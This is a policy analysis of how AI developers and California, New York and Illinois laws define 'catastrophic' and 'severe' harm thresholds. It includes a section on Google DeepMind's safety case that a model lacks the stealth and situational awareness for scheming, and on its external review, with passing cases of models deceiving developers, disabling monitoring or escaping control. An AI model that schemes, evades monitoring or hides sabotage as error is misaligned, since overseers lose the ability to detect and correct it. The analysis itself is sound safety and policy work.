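There is a good case for keeping an internal policy focused on the worst outcomes. Anthropic wants the Responsible Scaling Policy to focus on the risks it considers most important, not expand to cover every legal obligation. Laws differ between jurisdictions, and a company that copied each new definition into its main safety policy would keep rewriting the policy for reasons unrelated to safety. Some outcomes Anthropic fears, such as a sudden shift in the global balance of power, also have no natural casualty figure. The lower legal threshold still applies, so if a model might help someone kill 60 people in a way that SB 53 covers, Anthropic must deal with that risk under its compliance framework, even if its voluntary policy would not call the event catastrophic.

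Anthropic also seems to think that harm at the Californian threshold matters. One option in its June proposal is a government agency that could seek fines or a ban on further releases when a developer's models pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite their safeguards. If lawmakers adopted that option together with California's figures, a significant risk of just over 50 casualties could stop a release. That is a far heavier consequence than any the Responsible Scaling Policy attaches to harm of that size.

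Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for very different levels of harm, which could confuse readers. The term refers to threats to humanity or to global systems in its voluntary policy, but to as few as 51 serious injuries under the law that its compliance framework addresses. Anthropic deserves some credit for stating in the first footnote that the meanings differ, but people often read a conclusion without the policy that governs it. For instance, Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* claims that catastrophic harm from one form of misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A Californian official could take that as a claim about much smaller harms than Anthropic intended.

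OpenAI created a similar problem by using "severe harm" at two levels, but it gave figures for both, so readers can estimate the gap. They can't do that for Anthropic's voluntary policy. Anthropic proposes that a developer's public reports should let outsiders reach much the same conclusion about the level of risk as they would with full access to the developer's information. Outsiders can hardly do so without knowing roughly how much harm the developer means by "catastrophic".

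The lack of a figure also makes the policy harder to enforce, even through criticism. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi argued that the policy ultimately depends on trust, because it requires a "strong argument" instead of fixed measures and Anthropic can change its contents at any time. The open definition increases this reliance on trust. If a model contributed to an attack that killed 3,000 people, a critic could cite the 2023 text to argue that the attack was catastrophic in scale, but under the 2026 text Anthropic could reply that it had meant something worse. Anthropic acknowledges a similar difficulty when it warns that developers may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment.

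On balance, Anthropic is justified in using two levels but not in giving them the same name. A single figure would poorly represent the range of concerns in the voluntary policy, and Kasirzadeh's objection to arbitrary figures would apply to any number Anthropic picked. Separate names would remove most of the confusion and require little change. Anthropic already uses "global catastrophe" in its threshold for sabotage. It could use that term for the highest level throughout the policy and reserve "catastrophic risk" for its meaning in Californian law.

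## Google DeepMind and other developers' use of "severe" and "catastrophic"

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, builds its safety policy around "severe harm". The policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), contains no casualty or monetary figure, and its three-page glossary covers terms such as "safety case" and "alert threshold" but not "severe harm". Anthropic's voluntary policy has no figure either, but it does give examples, such as the destabilization of global systems.

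Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026. That version was still the newest in late September, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*.

### The line between "severe" and "significant"

Google DeepMind calls its main capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set one, the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum abilities the model would need to do so. Version 3.1 of its framework added a lower kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, for abilities that could lead to "significant but not severe" harm.

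Google DeepMind sets a critical and a tracked threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both concern models that help attackers with low to medium resources. A model reaches the critical level if this help results in "additional expected harm at severe scale", and the tracked level if it creates a material risk of attacks that would do significant harm. A team member at GovAI, an AI policy research centre, noted in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the company doesn't explain how significant and severe harm differ in practice.

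This matters more than it would in OpenAI's framework, where the levels describe what a model can do and the severity figure affects the tests only indirectly. Google DeepMind's two weapons levels differ almost entirely in how bad the harm is. Suppose a model could help a small group make a nerve agent and kill about 200 people. The model would reach the critical level if severe harm began at 100 deaths, but only the tracked level if it began at 1,000.

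Google DeepMind also sets stricter requirements at the critical level than at the tracked level. At the critical level, it requires a safety case before a general release and recommends security that can protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. At the tracked level, it requires only an assessment of the residual risk and whatever security it judges adequate. Its stated aim of informing governments about a dangerous model applies only at the critical level.

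Cyberattacks and manipulation have no tracked level. A model that helped criminals cause $5 billion of damage would therefore reach either the critical level for cyberattacks or no level, depending on whether that damage counts as "severe".

A figure alone would not make these thresholds clear, because the phrase "expected harm at severe scale" has two readings. In statistics, expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose that severe harm begins at 1,000 deaths, and that a model raises the chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from 1 per cent to 3 per cent. The additional expected harm is 2 per cent of 10,000, or 200 deaths. The model falls short of the threshold if the expected harm itself must be severe, but crosses it if the model need only make a severe attack more likely. The second reading is more sensible, since under the first a model could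 triple the chance of such an attack without crossing the threshold. But the second reading leaves open how much more likely the attack has to become.

Because Google DeepMind sets no numerical threshold for severe harm, it can include harms that are hard to count. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025 because it did not fit the company's criteria for severe harm. Google DeepMind has kept a critical level, which it calls exploratory, for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably result in additional expected harm at severe scale. The company can apply the level without showing that manipulation would kill thousands of people, but it can't say how much change in belief would be severe.

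Google DeepMind uses "significant" differently in the other tracked level, which covers stealth and situational awareness. Situational awareness is a model's ability to discover and use facts about its own deployment. A model reaches this level if the company cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control. It seems strange to classify undermining human control as less than severe, since the resulting harm has no obvious upper limit. The company describes the level as a baseline above which the risks of misalignment (a model having aims its developers did not intend) "may begin to arise". The lower tier seems to mean an early stage of danger here, whereas for weapons it means fewer victims.

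Google DeepMind uses "catastrophic" only once, to describe what could happen if people had unrestricted access to a model that can fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams. It does not say whether a catastrophic outcome is worse than a severe one.

Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a second framework for legal compliance. This is an advantage, because the other two companies ended up using the same term for two levels of harm. The GovAI author tentatively welcomes Google DeepMind's single document. But California's threshold of 50 casualties also applies to Google, and readers of the framework cannot tell whether Google DeepMind would call a harm of that size severe, significant or neither.

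Google DeepMind has already had to apply the distinction. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the model separately against the critical and tracked levels for weapons. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company wrote in its summary of the assessment that it could not rule out various thresholds. Someone who knows only the framework's wording would not know how bad a harm the company could not rule out.

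### "The purview of society"

A year before version 3.1, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind defined severe harms in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and deliberately left the exact threshold unspecified. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) quote the passage in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, a critique of one of the company's safety arguments.

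Shah and colleagues classified only the extremes. They did not count harms that happen regularly as severe, such as the crash of a self-driving car, since cars with human drivers crash fatally all the time. The permanent destruction of humanity clearly did count. They wrote that classifying everything in between "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide" and that society should decide based on its collective tolerance of risk.

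The lower end can be ambiguous. If a faulty update made 10,000 self-driving cars crash on the same afternoon, each crash would be of a familiar kind, but the event as a whole would be unprecedented. Whether it is "regular" depends on whether one counts the crashes or the update. The results of a test based on frequency could also change over time. If AI made billion-dollar cyberattacks a monthly occurrence, they would become regular and no longer count as severe, even though they would be doing more damage in total.

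The 2025 definition of a severe harm as one that would "significantly harm humanity" also fits badly with the 2026 framework, where "significant" describes the tier below severe.

The claim that society should decide is reasonable, and society began to do so when California enacted SB 53, five months after Shah and colleagues' paper. Google DeepMind could have adopted the law's figures in version 3.1, or at least explained how its own terms relate to them. In Google DeepMind's defence, California is only one state, and other governments have set different thresholds.

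### A safety case without a definition

The missing definition caused a practical problem when outsiders tried to check one of Google DeepMind's arguments. In May 2025, Phuong and colleagues at the company published a safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm in this way when the company used it internally. The argument has two steps:

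1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did poorly on tests of them.

In the first step, Phuong and colleagues compared models with employees. They reasoned that because ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their company, a model under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as those few to succeed.

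The strength of this argument depends on where the threshold for severe harm is set. Killing thousands of people from inside a technology company presumably takes far more stealth than deleting a colleague's files, which takes very little. A higher threshold makes it easier to argue that a model is incapable of severe harm, but it also makes the conclusion less useful, because proof that a model could not kill thousands of people would not show that it couldn't kill 60.

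Phuong and colleagues did not define severe harm. Their examples were persuasion, self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself) and cyberattacks, which are activities that could do almost any amount of damage, small or large.

Barrett and five colleagues reviewed the case, each working about one day a week for three months, or roughly four months of one person's time. They came from a taskforce run by Arcadia Impact, from City St George's, University of London, and from the non-profit SaferAI. They had limited contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

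The team concluded that nobody can review a safety case without a full definition of the property it is meant to establish, so they wrote their own. They defined severe harm as a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They based the definition on New York's RAISE Act and a British government scale.

By "100 to 1,000 deaths" the team clearly meant more than 100, since their appendix gives the threshold as "greater than 100 fatalities". The range comes from one level of the British scale and, read literally, would exclude a disaster that killed 5,000 people. Their threshold is close to California's, with the same sum of money and twice the number of deaths, and far below OpenAI's.

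### The two counter-examples

The team used their definition to challenge the first step of Google DeepMind's argument. They looked for cases where people under ordinary oversight had caused severe harm without exceptional stealth, and gave two main examples.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. Barrett and colleagues put the losses at $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases, a single change got through the normal controls without anyone having to hide it, and reached systems where it could do enormous damage.

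Whether these cases refute the argument depends largely on the severity threshold:

| Threshold for severe financial harm | CrowdStrike, UK losses of $2 billion | Knight Capital, $460 million |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues: more than $1 billion | Above | Below |
| Frontier Model Forum: tens of billions, so at least $10 billion | Below | Below |
| OpenAI: hundreds of billions, so at least $100 billion | Below | Below |

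Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the team's own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, and much of that money presumably went to whoever was on the other side of the trades. The case is still good evidence that ordinary controls can fail within minutes.

The CrowdStrike outage meets the threshold, with some uncertainty. The news report the team cites for British losses has a headline figure of "up to £2.3bn", the top of an estimate. Worldwide losses must have been higher, but they would need to be 50 times the British losses to reach $100 billion. The team also counts all "losses", although it describes the New York law as covering property damage, which might exclude the business that firms missed during the outage.

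A third case, at the bank Société Générale, appears in an appendix without a figure. It would have been worth developing because a trader there had concealed unauthorized bets, which resembles scheming more closely than the other two cases, which were honest mistakes.

Google DeepMind could object, though only weakly, that CrowdStrike was an accident while its argument concerned deliberate and covert harm. The safety case's main claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which does not mention scheming. The team understood that Google DeepMind had made the claim this broad on purpose, because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. An accident that got past normal oversight is a fair test of that assumption. A saboteur could also disguise a harmful change as an honest mistake, and reviewers who miss honest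 mistakes may well miss disguised sabotage.

Google DeepMind could reply more effectively that it had meant something worse than the CrowdStrike outage. Few people would say that the outage significantly harmed humanity, which was the company's wording in 2025. If the threshold were hundreds of billions of dollars, neither of the team's main examples would contradict the claim. But the company could give this reply to almost any example, because it never specified an amount.

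Part of the team's challenge holds at any threshold. Phuong and colleagues labelled their evidence for the power of oversight "threat modelling and examples", but the team found only a short paragraph of assertion, which leaves the claim unsupported even if nobody can produce a counter-example. The team also argues that a deliberate attack through Google's own products could be far worse than the 2024 CrowdStrike outage. They put the number of Google's Android users at 3.8 billion, nearly 450 times the number of computers that crashed in that outage. Damage would not grow in proportion, because a phone failure costs much less than the failure of an airline's booking system. Still, the number of users makes it harder to assume that losses could not reach $100 billion.

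The team's criticisms of the tests depend even less on the definition. Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness were variations on one task, in which the model had to realise it could not finish its work without changing a configuration file. The team judged that the results were only weak evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the relevant abilities in real use. They also found no clear description of whether the system under review was the model alone or the model together with its tools, memory and monitoring.

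The required standard of evidence also does not depend much on the exact figure. Engineers in other industries demand far stricter evidence when a failure could kill one person than when it would only cause inconvenience. Systems that could kill 100 or 1,000 people would both need very rigorous assurance. The team therefore needed its definition for its counter-examples but not for most of its conclusions.

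Barrett and colleagues also asked why the safety case covered only severe harm and offered no assurance about lesser harms. They had studied version 3.0 of the framework, but version 3.1 appeared ten days before their review. The newer version partly answers their question, because Google DeepMind now periodically assesses the risk from any model that reaches the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, though it does not require a safety case at that level. The framework's glossary entry for "safety case" still refers readers to Phuong and colleagues' paper.

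### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA

Other developers also define their thresholds in terms of severe or catastrophic outcomes. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, covers 12 published policies, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. It describes their capability thresholds as the points at which particular abilities "would pose severe risk and require new mitigations".

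Although developers agree on the term "catastrophic", they share no standard figure for how much harm it means, as the Frontier Model Forum noted in June 2025. The Forum itself described catastrophic potential as grave harm to "many people" or economic losses in the tens of billions of dollars.

The Forum's description puts losses in the tens of billions of dollars but gives no number for the "many people" harmed, a phrase similar to "many individuals" in OpenAI's 2023 definition. The dollar figure is similar to a British government threshold that the Forum cites in the same report, but about a tenth of the threshold set by OpenAI, which is a Forum member. A cyberattack that cost $50 billion would count as large-scale for the Forum but fall well below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

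The Forum gives more detail on how companies judge what a model adds to existing dangers. The table compares the Forum's account of three companies in mid-2025 with Google DeepMind's 2026 framework.

| Developer | What the company compares the model with | When the company accepts the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | A world without generative AI | The residual risk is at an "acceptable level" after safeguards |
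| Meta | Existing tools and resources, including other advanced models; the outcome must be "net new" | The rating of Moderate, High or Critical for the planned release permits it |
| Microsoft | Tools and information already available, including models that anyone can download | Tests before release show that safeguards "effectively reduce potential harms" |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools; the model must give "material 'uplift'" | Safeguards "appropriately mitigate the risks" |

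These tests mostly measure how much a model contributes to a harm and give little indication of how large the harm would be. If a model gave a group substantial help with a plan to poison 60 people, Amazon could conclude that the help was a material uplift and still have to decide whether 60 victims were enough to matter under its policy.

Meta uses severity more directly. It rates a model by its potential to enable catastrophic scenarios in the planned release setting. The same model could receive a higher rating if Meta let anyone download it than if Meta kept it on its own servers. Meta presumably settles much of the question of severity when it chooses which scenarios to examine. An ability counts if it is "essential to enabling the realization of a threat scenario", and the Forum's example is PhD-level biological knowledge.

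A developer's choice of baseline can matter more than its choice of severity threshold. If a rival's model already helps people make a particular poison, Meta might not count the result as "net new", even if the poison could kill thousands. Google DeepMind would count the full effect when deciding whether its model had reached a critical level, because it compares the model with a world that has no generative AI. It may still take the rival's model into account later, when deciding whether the residual risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if a similar model with weak safeguards is already public.

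The Forum calls the danger in this reasoning "risk creep": many releases that each add little could together make a disaster much more likely.

### Whether to leave the term open

One reason to avoid a figure is that it could give a false impression of precision. Estimates of harm from advanced AI rely heavily on expert opinion, and Google DeepMind admits that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". If a company cannot tell whether a model would help to kill 400 people or 4,000, a threshold of 1,000 deaths will not make its judgement more accurate, and readers might wrongly assume that the company had measured the expected harm. Kasirzadeh's objection to arbitrary figures also applies to any number.

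This is a good reason for caution about claims that a model falls just below a threshold. It is a weaker reason for having no threshold, because a company can define a level of harm without being able to estimate harm accurately. A company could use a rough figure, such as "on the order of a thousand deaths", to show readers what it means without suggesting that it can predict the number of victims.

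The argument from legitimacy is more serious. A company that sets the threshold at 1,000 deaths seems to be deciding for everyone that 900 deaths deserve less attention, and it profits from the models it is judging. The Frontier Model Forum argues that the acceptable balance of risk and benefit is ultimately a matter for public discussion, with input from many groups. Shah and colleagues took a similar position when they left the definition of severe harm to society.

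Barrett and colleagues reply that society has not reached a consensus, and that until it does, Google DeepMind has a duty to state the scale of harm its safety case covers. This is much less than Shah and colleagues declined to provide, because a company can say what it means by "severe" in one document without claiming to settle the question for everyone else. The Forum itself accepts that developers can be transparent about their thresholds.

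Leaving the term undefined also leaves the decision with the company rather than society. When Google DeepMind assesses a model against both its critical and tracked levels for weapons, its staff have to distinguish severe harm from significant harm. They may use a number, a set of scenarios or their own sense of proportion. Shah and colleagues said this decision was not the company's to make, and people outside the company cannot see how it makes it.

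A better reason for some flexibility is that a single casualty figure would not suit harms that are hard to count, such as manipulation or the loss of human control. But a company could still give a figure for weapons and cyberattacks, where deaths and losses are the obvious measures, and describe the rest in words.

A written figure is useful even when it is imperfect. The review by Barrett and colleagues sets its threshold at $1 billion, so readers can check its examples and find that Knight Capital falls short. Without a figure from Google DeepMind, readers cannot do the same for its claim that its model could not cause severe harm.

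## The casualty and dollar thresholds in American state law

Google DeepMind left it to society to define severe harm. Since then, three American states have enacted definitions of catastrophic risk with exact figures. California's SB 53 came first, and in 2026 New York and Illinois adopted almost the same wording, including its threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. California's lawmakers do not appear to have recorded why they chose these figures.

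### California's definition, clause by clause

SB 53 requires a "foreseeable and material risk" but defines neither adjective. Lawyers would usually call a risk foreseeable if a sensible developer could have anticipated it, and material if it was big enough to affect a decision. A 1 in 100 chance of 60 deaths would surely be material, and a 1 in 10 billion chance probably would not, but the act sets no probability threshold between them. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a floor vote, records a complaint from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, that the definition lacked "clear and objective thresholds". The complaint is fair about likelihood but not about severity, for which the definition gives two exact figures.

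The risk must come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, defined as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Storage matters because a thief could steal an unreleased model and use it in an attack.

The act does not define "serious injury". The legislature's staff shortened the test to "more than 50 deaths" in their summary of the bill, so OpenAI's similar omission may well have been innocent.

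Property can be tangible or intangible, but a fall in the value of shares doesn't count. If an attack destroyed $300 million of equipment and the victim's market value fell by $5 billion, the loss under the act would be $300 million. Without this exclusion, an embarrassing but harmless incident could easily count as "catastrophic", since a 1 per cent fall in the shares of a company worth $1 trillion is a loss of $10 billion.

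Of the act's three kinds of conduct, only expert-level help with a weapon involves a person misusing a model that follows instructions. In the other two, the model acts without oversight or escapes control. The July 2025 version of the bill also covered a model that could "assist in a cyberattack".

The act then excludes three sources of risk:

- **Public information.** A model's output doesn't count if the same information is publicly available "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse its chatbot by pointing to a rival's, much as Google DeepMind compares its models with a world that has no generative AI. The exclusion probably wouldn't cover a model that assembled a recipe for a weapon from 40 scattered papers, because nobody had published the recipe in that form.
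- **Lawful activity of the federal government.** A lawful military operation that used a model and killed 500 people would fall outside the act.
- **Other software.** Harm that a model causes in combination with other software doesn't count if the model made no material contribution. The main definition already requires a material contribution, so this exclusion seems to change nothing. It may reassure developers whose models other companies build into their products.

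### Where the figures came from

SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a much stricter bill that the same author, state senator Scott Wiener, proposed in 2024. SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of whether people used them in high-risk settings. In the passages of his veto message that legislative staff quoted, he did not object to how the bill measured harm.

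Newsom then appointed a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. They advised lawmakers to focus on risks beyond those society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. Wiener used their report to write SB 53. At the start of July, the bill set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

The change to 50 came later that month. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, defends the original figures as a high threshold that captures "only the most dire situations". It discusses amendments that Wiener had accepted on transparency, audits, reporting and penalties, but not the change to the casualty figure. The new number appears only in the marked-up bill at the end, after a sentence about "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments", although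 halving the casualty threshold is a substantive change.

A second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, for a hearing on 11 September, uses the threshold of 50 throughout and no longer contains the sentence about dire situations. The legislature's analyses do not appear to give a reason for the thresholds of 100, 50 or $1 billion.

The July amendments mostly strengthened the bill, and a lower casualty threshold is consistent with that. Over the following weeks, legislators weakened the bill to satisfy opponents. They removed independent audits, raised the revenue above which the main duties apply from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, but they kept the casualty threshold at 50.

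However, the definition also became narrower. In early July, the harm could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but by 5 September only "a single incident" remained. Together, the changes mean that a single poison attack needs half as many casualties to count, but a long campaign of smaller attacks may not count at all.

Lowering the casualty threshold from 100 to 50 while keeping the property threshold at $1 billion also doubled the implied value of a casualty, from $10 million of property to $20 million. There is no record that legislators discussed this, and they may never have thought of the figures this way. A threshold also doesn't have to express an exchange rate between lives and money.

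Kasirzadeh's criticism that developers choose such thresholds without rigorous justification therefore applies to California too. The legislature has one advantage over a company, because its members were elected and debated the bill in public.

The figures may also stay unchanged for a long time. The act requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year to the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", but not to the definition of catastrophic risk. The $1 billion threshold is also not adjusted for inflation. If inflation ran at 3 per cent a year, $1 billion in ten years would be worth about $740 million in today's money.

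### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature originally chose different figures. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as it passed both houses in 2025, defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, according to the trade publication PYMNTS. It also barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of such harm.

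Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that she and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, agreed on a compromise that used much of California's text. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals and replaces the earlier version. The new version drops the prohibition on risky releases, and its definition of catastrophic risk matches California's in substance, including the exclusion of share values. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*.

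New York thus lowered its threshold from 100 to 50 as part of a deal over the whole text, and probably not because anyone there had reconsidered how many casualties count as a catastrophe. The older figure still appears in Barrett and colleagues' review of Google DeepMind's safety case, which they published a month after Hochul signed the amendment.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315. Law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the law's definition "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits. California had dropped the same idea. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier Senate version of SB 315, has the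 audits begin in 2028 and check whether a company has met its duties, including following its own framework.

A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), defines critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. An attack with 70 casualties would count under SB 315 but not under SB 3444.

| Text | Deaths or serious injuries | Property damage | Deadline for reporting an incident |
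|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, early July 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | 15 days |
| California SB 53, enacted September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed in 2025 | At least 100 | At least $1 billion | 72 hours |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315, signed July 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | 72 hours in the Senate's text |

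The history suggests that California chose the figures without explanation and that New York and Illinois copied them, rather than each state independently judging 50 to be the right number. The shared definition does let a developer assess a model once for all three states. New York's and Illinois's laws both take effect on 1 January 2027.

### When one injury is enough

Developers must report some events far smaller than a catastrophe. All three states use the same list of "critical safety incidents", which is separate from the European Union's category of serious incidents.

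| Event | Harm that makes it reportable |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission | One death or bodily injury |
| The developer loses control of a model | One death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | None, but the behaviour must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

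An injury doesn't have to be serious for a loss of control to be reportable. If a model running warehouse machinery ignored a command to stop and broke a worker's finger, the developer would probably have to report it. This low threshold makes sense because the same fault could kill many people in another setting, and regulators can learn about it while the harm is still small.

The law has no similarly low threshold for monetary damage. A model that escaped control and destroyed $900 million of property without injuring anyone would not meet the loss-of-control test, and the damage would be too small to count as a catastrophe. The July bill would have covered this case because it included loss of control that damaged property. It also covered any theft of model weights, even if no one was hurt. Legislators later limited both categories to events that cause death or injury, so if a foreign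 government stole a company's most dangerous model, the company might not have to report the theft under this law.

SB 53 has another gap for deliberate misuse. Suppose a model gives expert help with a nerve agent to a terrorist, whose attack kills 40 people. The developer never lost control of the model, nobody stole its weights, and the model deceived no one, so the only remaining category is a catastrophic risk that has come true. On a literal reading, 40 deaths are too few. A lawyer could reply that the risk was catastrophic beforehand and that the attack killed fewer people than it might have. The literal reading seems more natural, since SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 casualties.

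Committee staff apparently understood the duty more broadly. Their September analysis gives the discovery that a model "helped develop a bioweapon" as an example of an incident a developer must report immediately. But if nobody has released the weapon, it has caused no harm, and the discovery does not clearly fit any of the four categories. The law should make clear whether a developer must report such a discovery, even though a responsible company would call the police anyway.

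Deception is the only category that requires no actual harm. If a model secretly switched off its monitoring during ordinary programming work, the developer would have to judge whether this materially increased the likelihood of an event with more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Two companies could easily judge the same behaviour differently.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, while New York gives them 72 hours from when they have enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. In both states, a developer that finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury from an incident must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from public records laws, and outsiders will mostly see anonymous annual totals, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

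### What the threshold triggers

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk mainly determines what a company must plan for and disclose. The law does not forbid a company to release a model that poses such a risk. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it identifies models that could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews those safeguards before release. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

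The July bill also required developers to explain why they were releasing a model if its release would pose a catastrophic risk. The final act has no such requirement.

The act constrains companies most through the commitments they make in their own frameworks. According to AGORA's copy of the law, a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each failure to comply with its framework. If a developer promises to withhold a model until certain safeguards are ready, California's attorney general can sue when it breaks that promise. This gives companies some reason to promise less. But they can't quietly weaken a framework later, because they must publish any material change and a justification for it within 30 days. Under SB 53, a change like OpenAI's unexplained switch from "many individuals" to "thousands" would probably need a justification.

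The penalties are small compared with the harms. California's maximum for one violation of SB 53 is a thousandth of the damage threshold. In New York the limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the act as first passed. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train a model, so up to $10 million if that cost was $100 million. But the penalties in SB 53 are for failures to plan, disclose or comply, and a company whose model causes deaths may still face lawsuits or prosecution under other laws.

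The definition also affects employees, because SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who feared an attack with 40 casualties would seem to fall outside this protection, though she might be covered if the company had also broken the act or another law. But few threats have a fixed number of victims. An attack that might kill 40 people could usually kill 60 in a busier place, and the engineer could reasonably report that larger risk.

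### Harms that never reach the threshold

The single-incident rule matters most when a model does a little damage many times. Suppose a model, acting without supervision, telephones 400,000 pensioners, pretends to be their bank and takes $5,000 from each, for a total of $2 billion. SB 53 covers "theft by false pretense", and stolen money should count as lost property. But if each call is a separate incident, the largest loss from any one incident is $5,000. A court might treat the whole fraud as one incident because one model carried it out by one method. The July wording would have left little room for dispute, since the fraud is plainly a "scheme".

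The single-incident rule fits theft by false pretences poorly, because fraudsters usually deceive their victims one at a time. A theft of this kind that costs more than $1 billion in a single incident would have to be something like a fake instruction to a very large bank.

A gradual rise in crime is even harder to count. If AI tools helped unrelated gangs raise a country's yearly cybercrime losses from $10 billion to $13 billion, the extra damage each year would be three times California's threshold, but no single theft would come close to it. The gangs would also be directing the models, so their attacks would fall outside the clause on unsupervised conduct. Nobody could tell which thefts would have happened without AI, because the increase would be visible only in the total.

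The limit to property may also exclude lost production. Suppose a model acting alone shuts down part of an electricity grid for three days. Burnt-out equipment and spoiled food cost $400 million, and factories lose $4 billion of production. If nobody is badly hurt, the event is catastrophic only if lost production counts as lost property. The exclusion of share values could support either answer. It suggests that legislators did not want to count a company's lost prospects, but also that they thought "intangible property" was broad enough to need an exception.

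Some of the dangers Wiener described may fall outside the act. At the September hearing, he mentioned models that make it easier to shut down the banking system or the electric grid, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). A model that makes an attack easier for people is usually under their direction, so the attack would not count however many people died. It might count if the attackers gave the model a general order and then left it to work alone.

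Wiener also mentioned chatbots that had encouraged children to kill themselves. He called this catastrophic for the families, but said that it "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill". It probably doesn't, because even if 60 people died this way in a year, each death would follow from a separate conversation, and the law usually treats encouraging suicide as a different crime from murder or assault.

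### Fixed thresholds and cumulative harm

A fixed threshold is useful because a company needs to know what the law covers before it writes a framework. In their comments on the whistleblower rules, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations asked for a "brightline threshold" because employees and companies could disagree about what is dangerous. The single-incident rule is useful because an incident has a date from which a reporting deadline can run, while a slow rise in fraud has no obvious day on which it becomes reportable. Investigators can also study a single incident as they would an air crash.

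A narrow definition may also have helped the bill pass. Wiener repeatedly described SB 53 as "light touch", and Newsom signed it a year after vetoing a stricter bill. Many of the harms it leaves out are already illegal. Police and banks deal with fraud, for example, and SB 53 does not relieve developers of their duties under other laws.

An exact casualty threshold is less helpful before an event than after it. Officials can count the casualties afterward and compare the total with 50, but a developer must decide in advance whether the chance of more than 50 casualties is "material", when the possible outcomes range from a failed attack to thousands of deaths. Most of the duties in SB 53 apply before an event.

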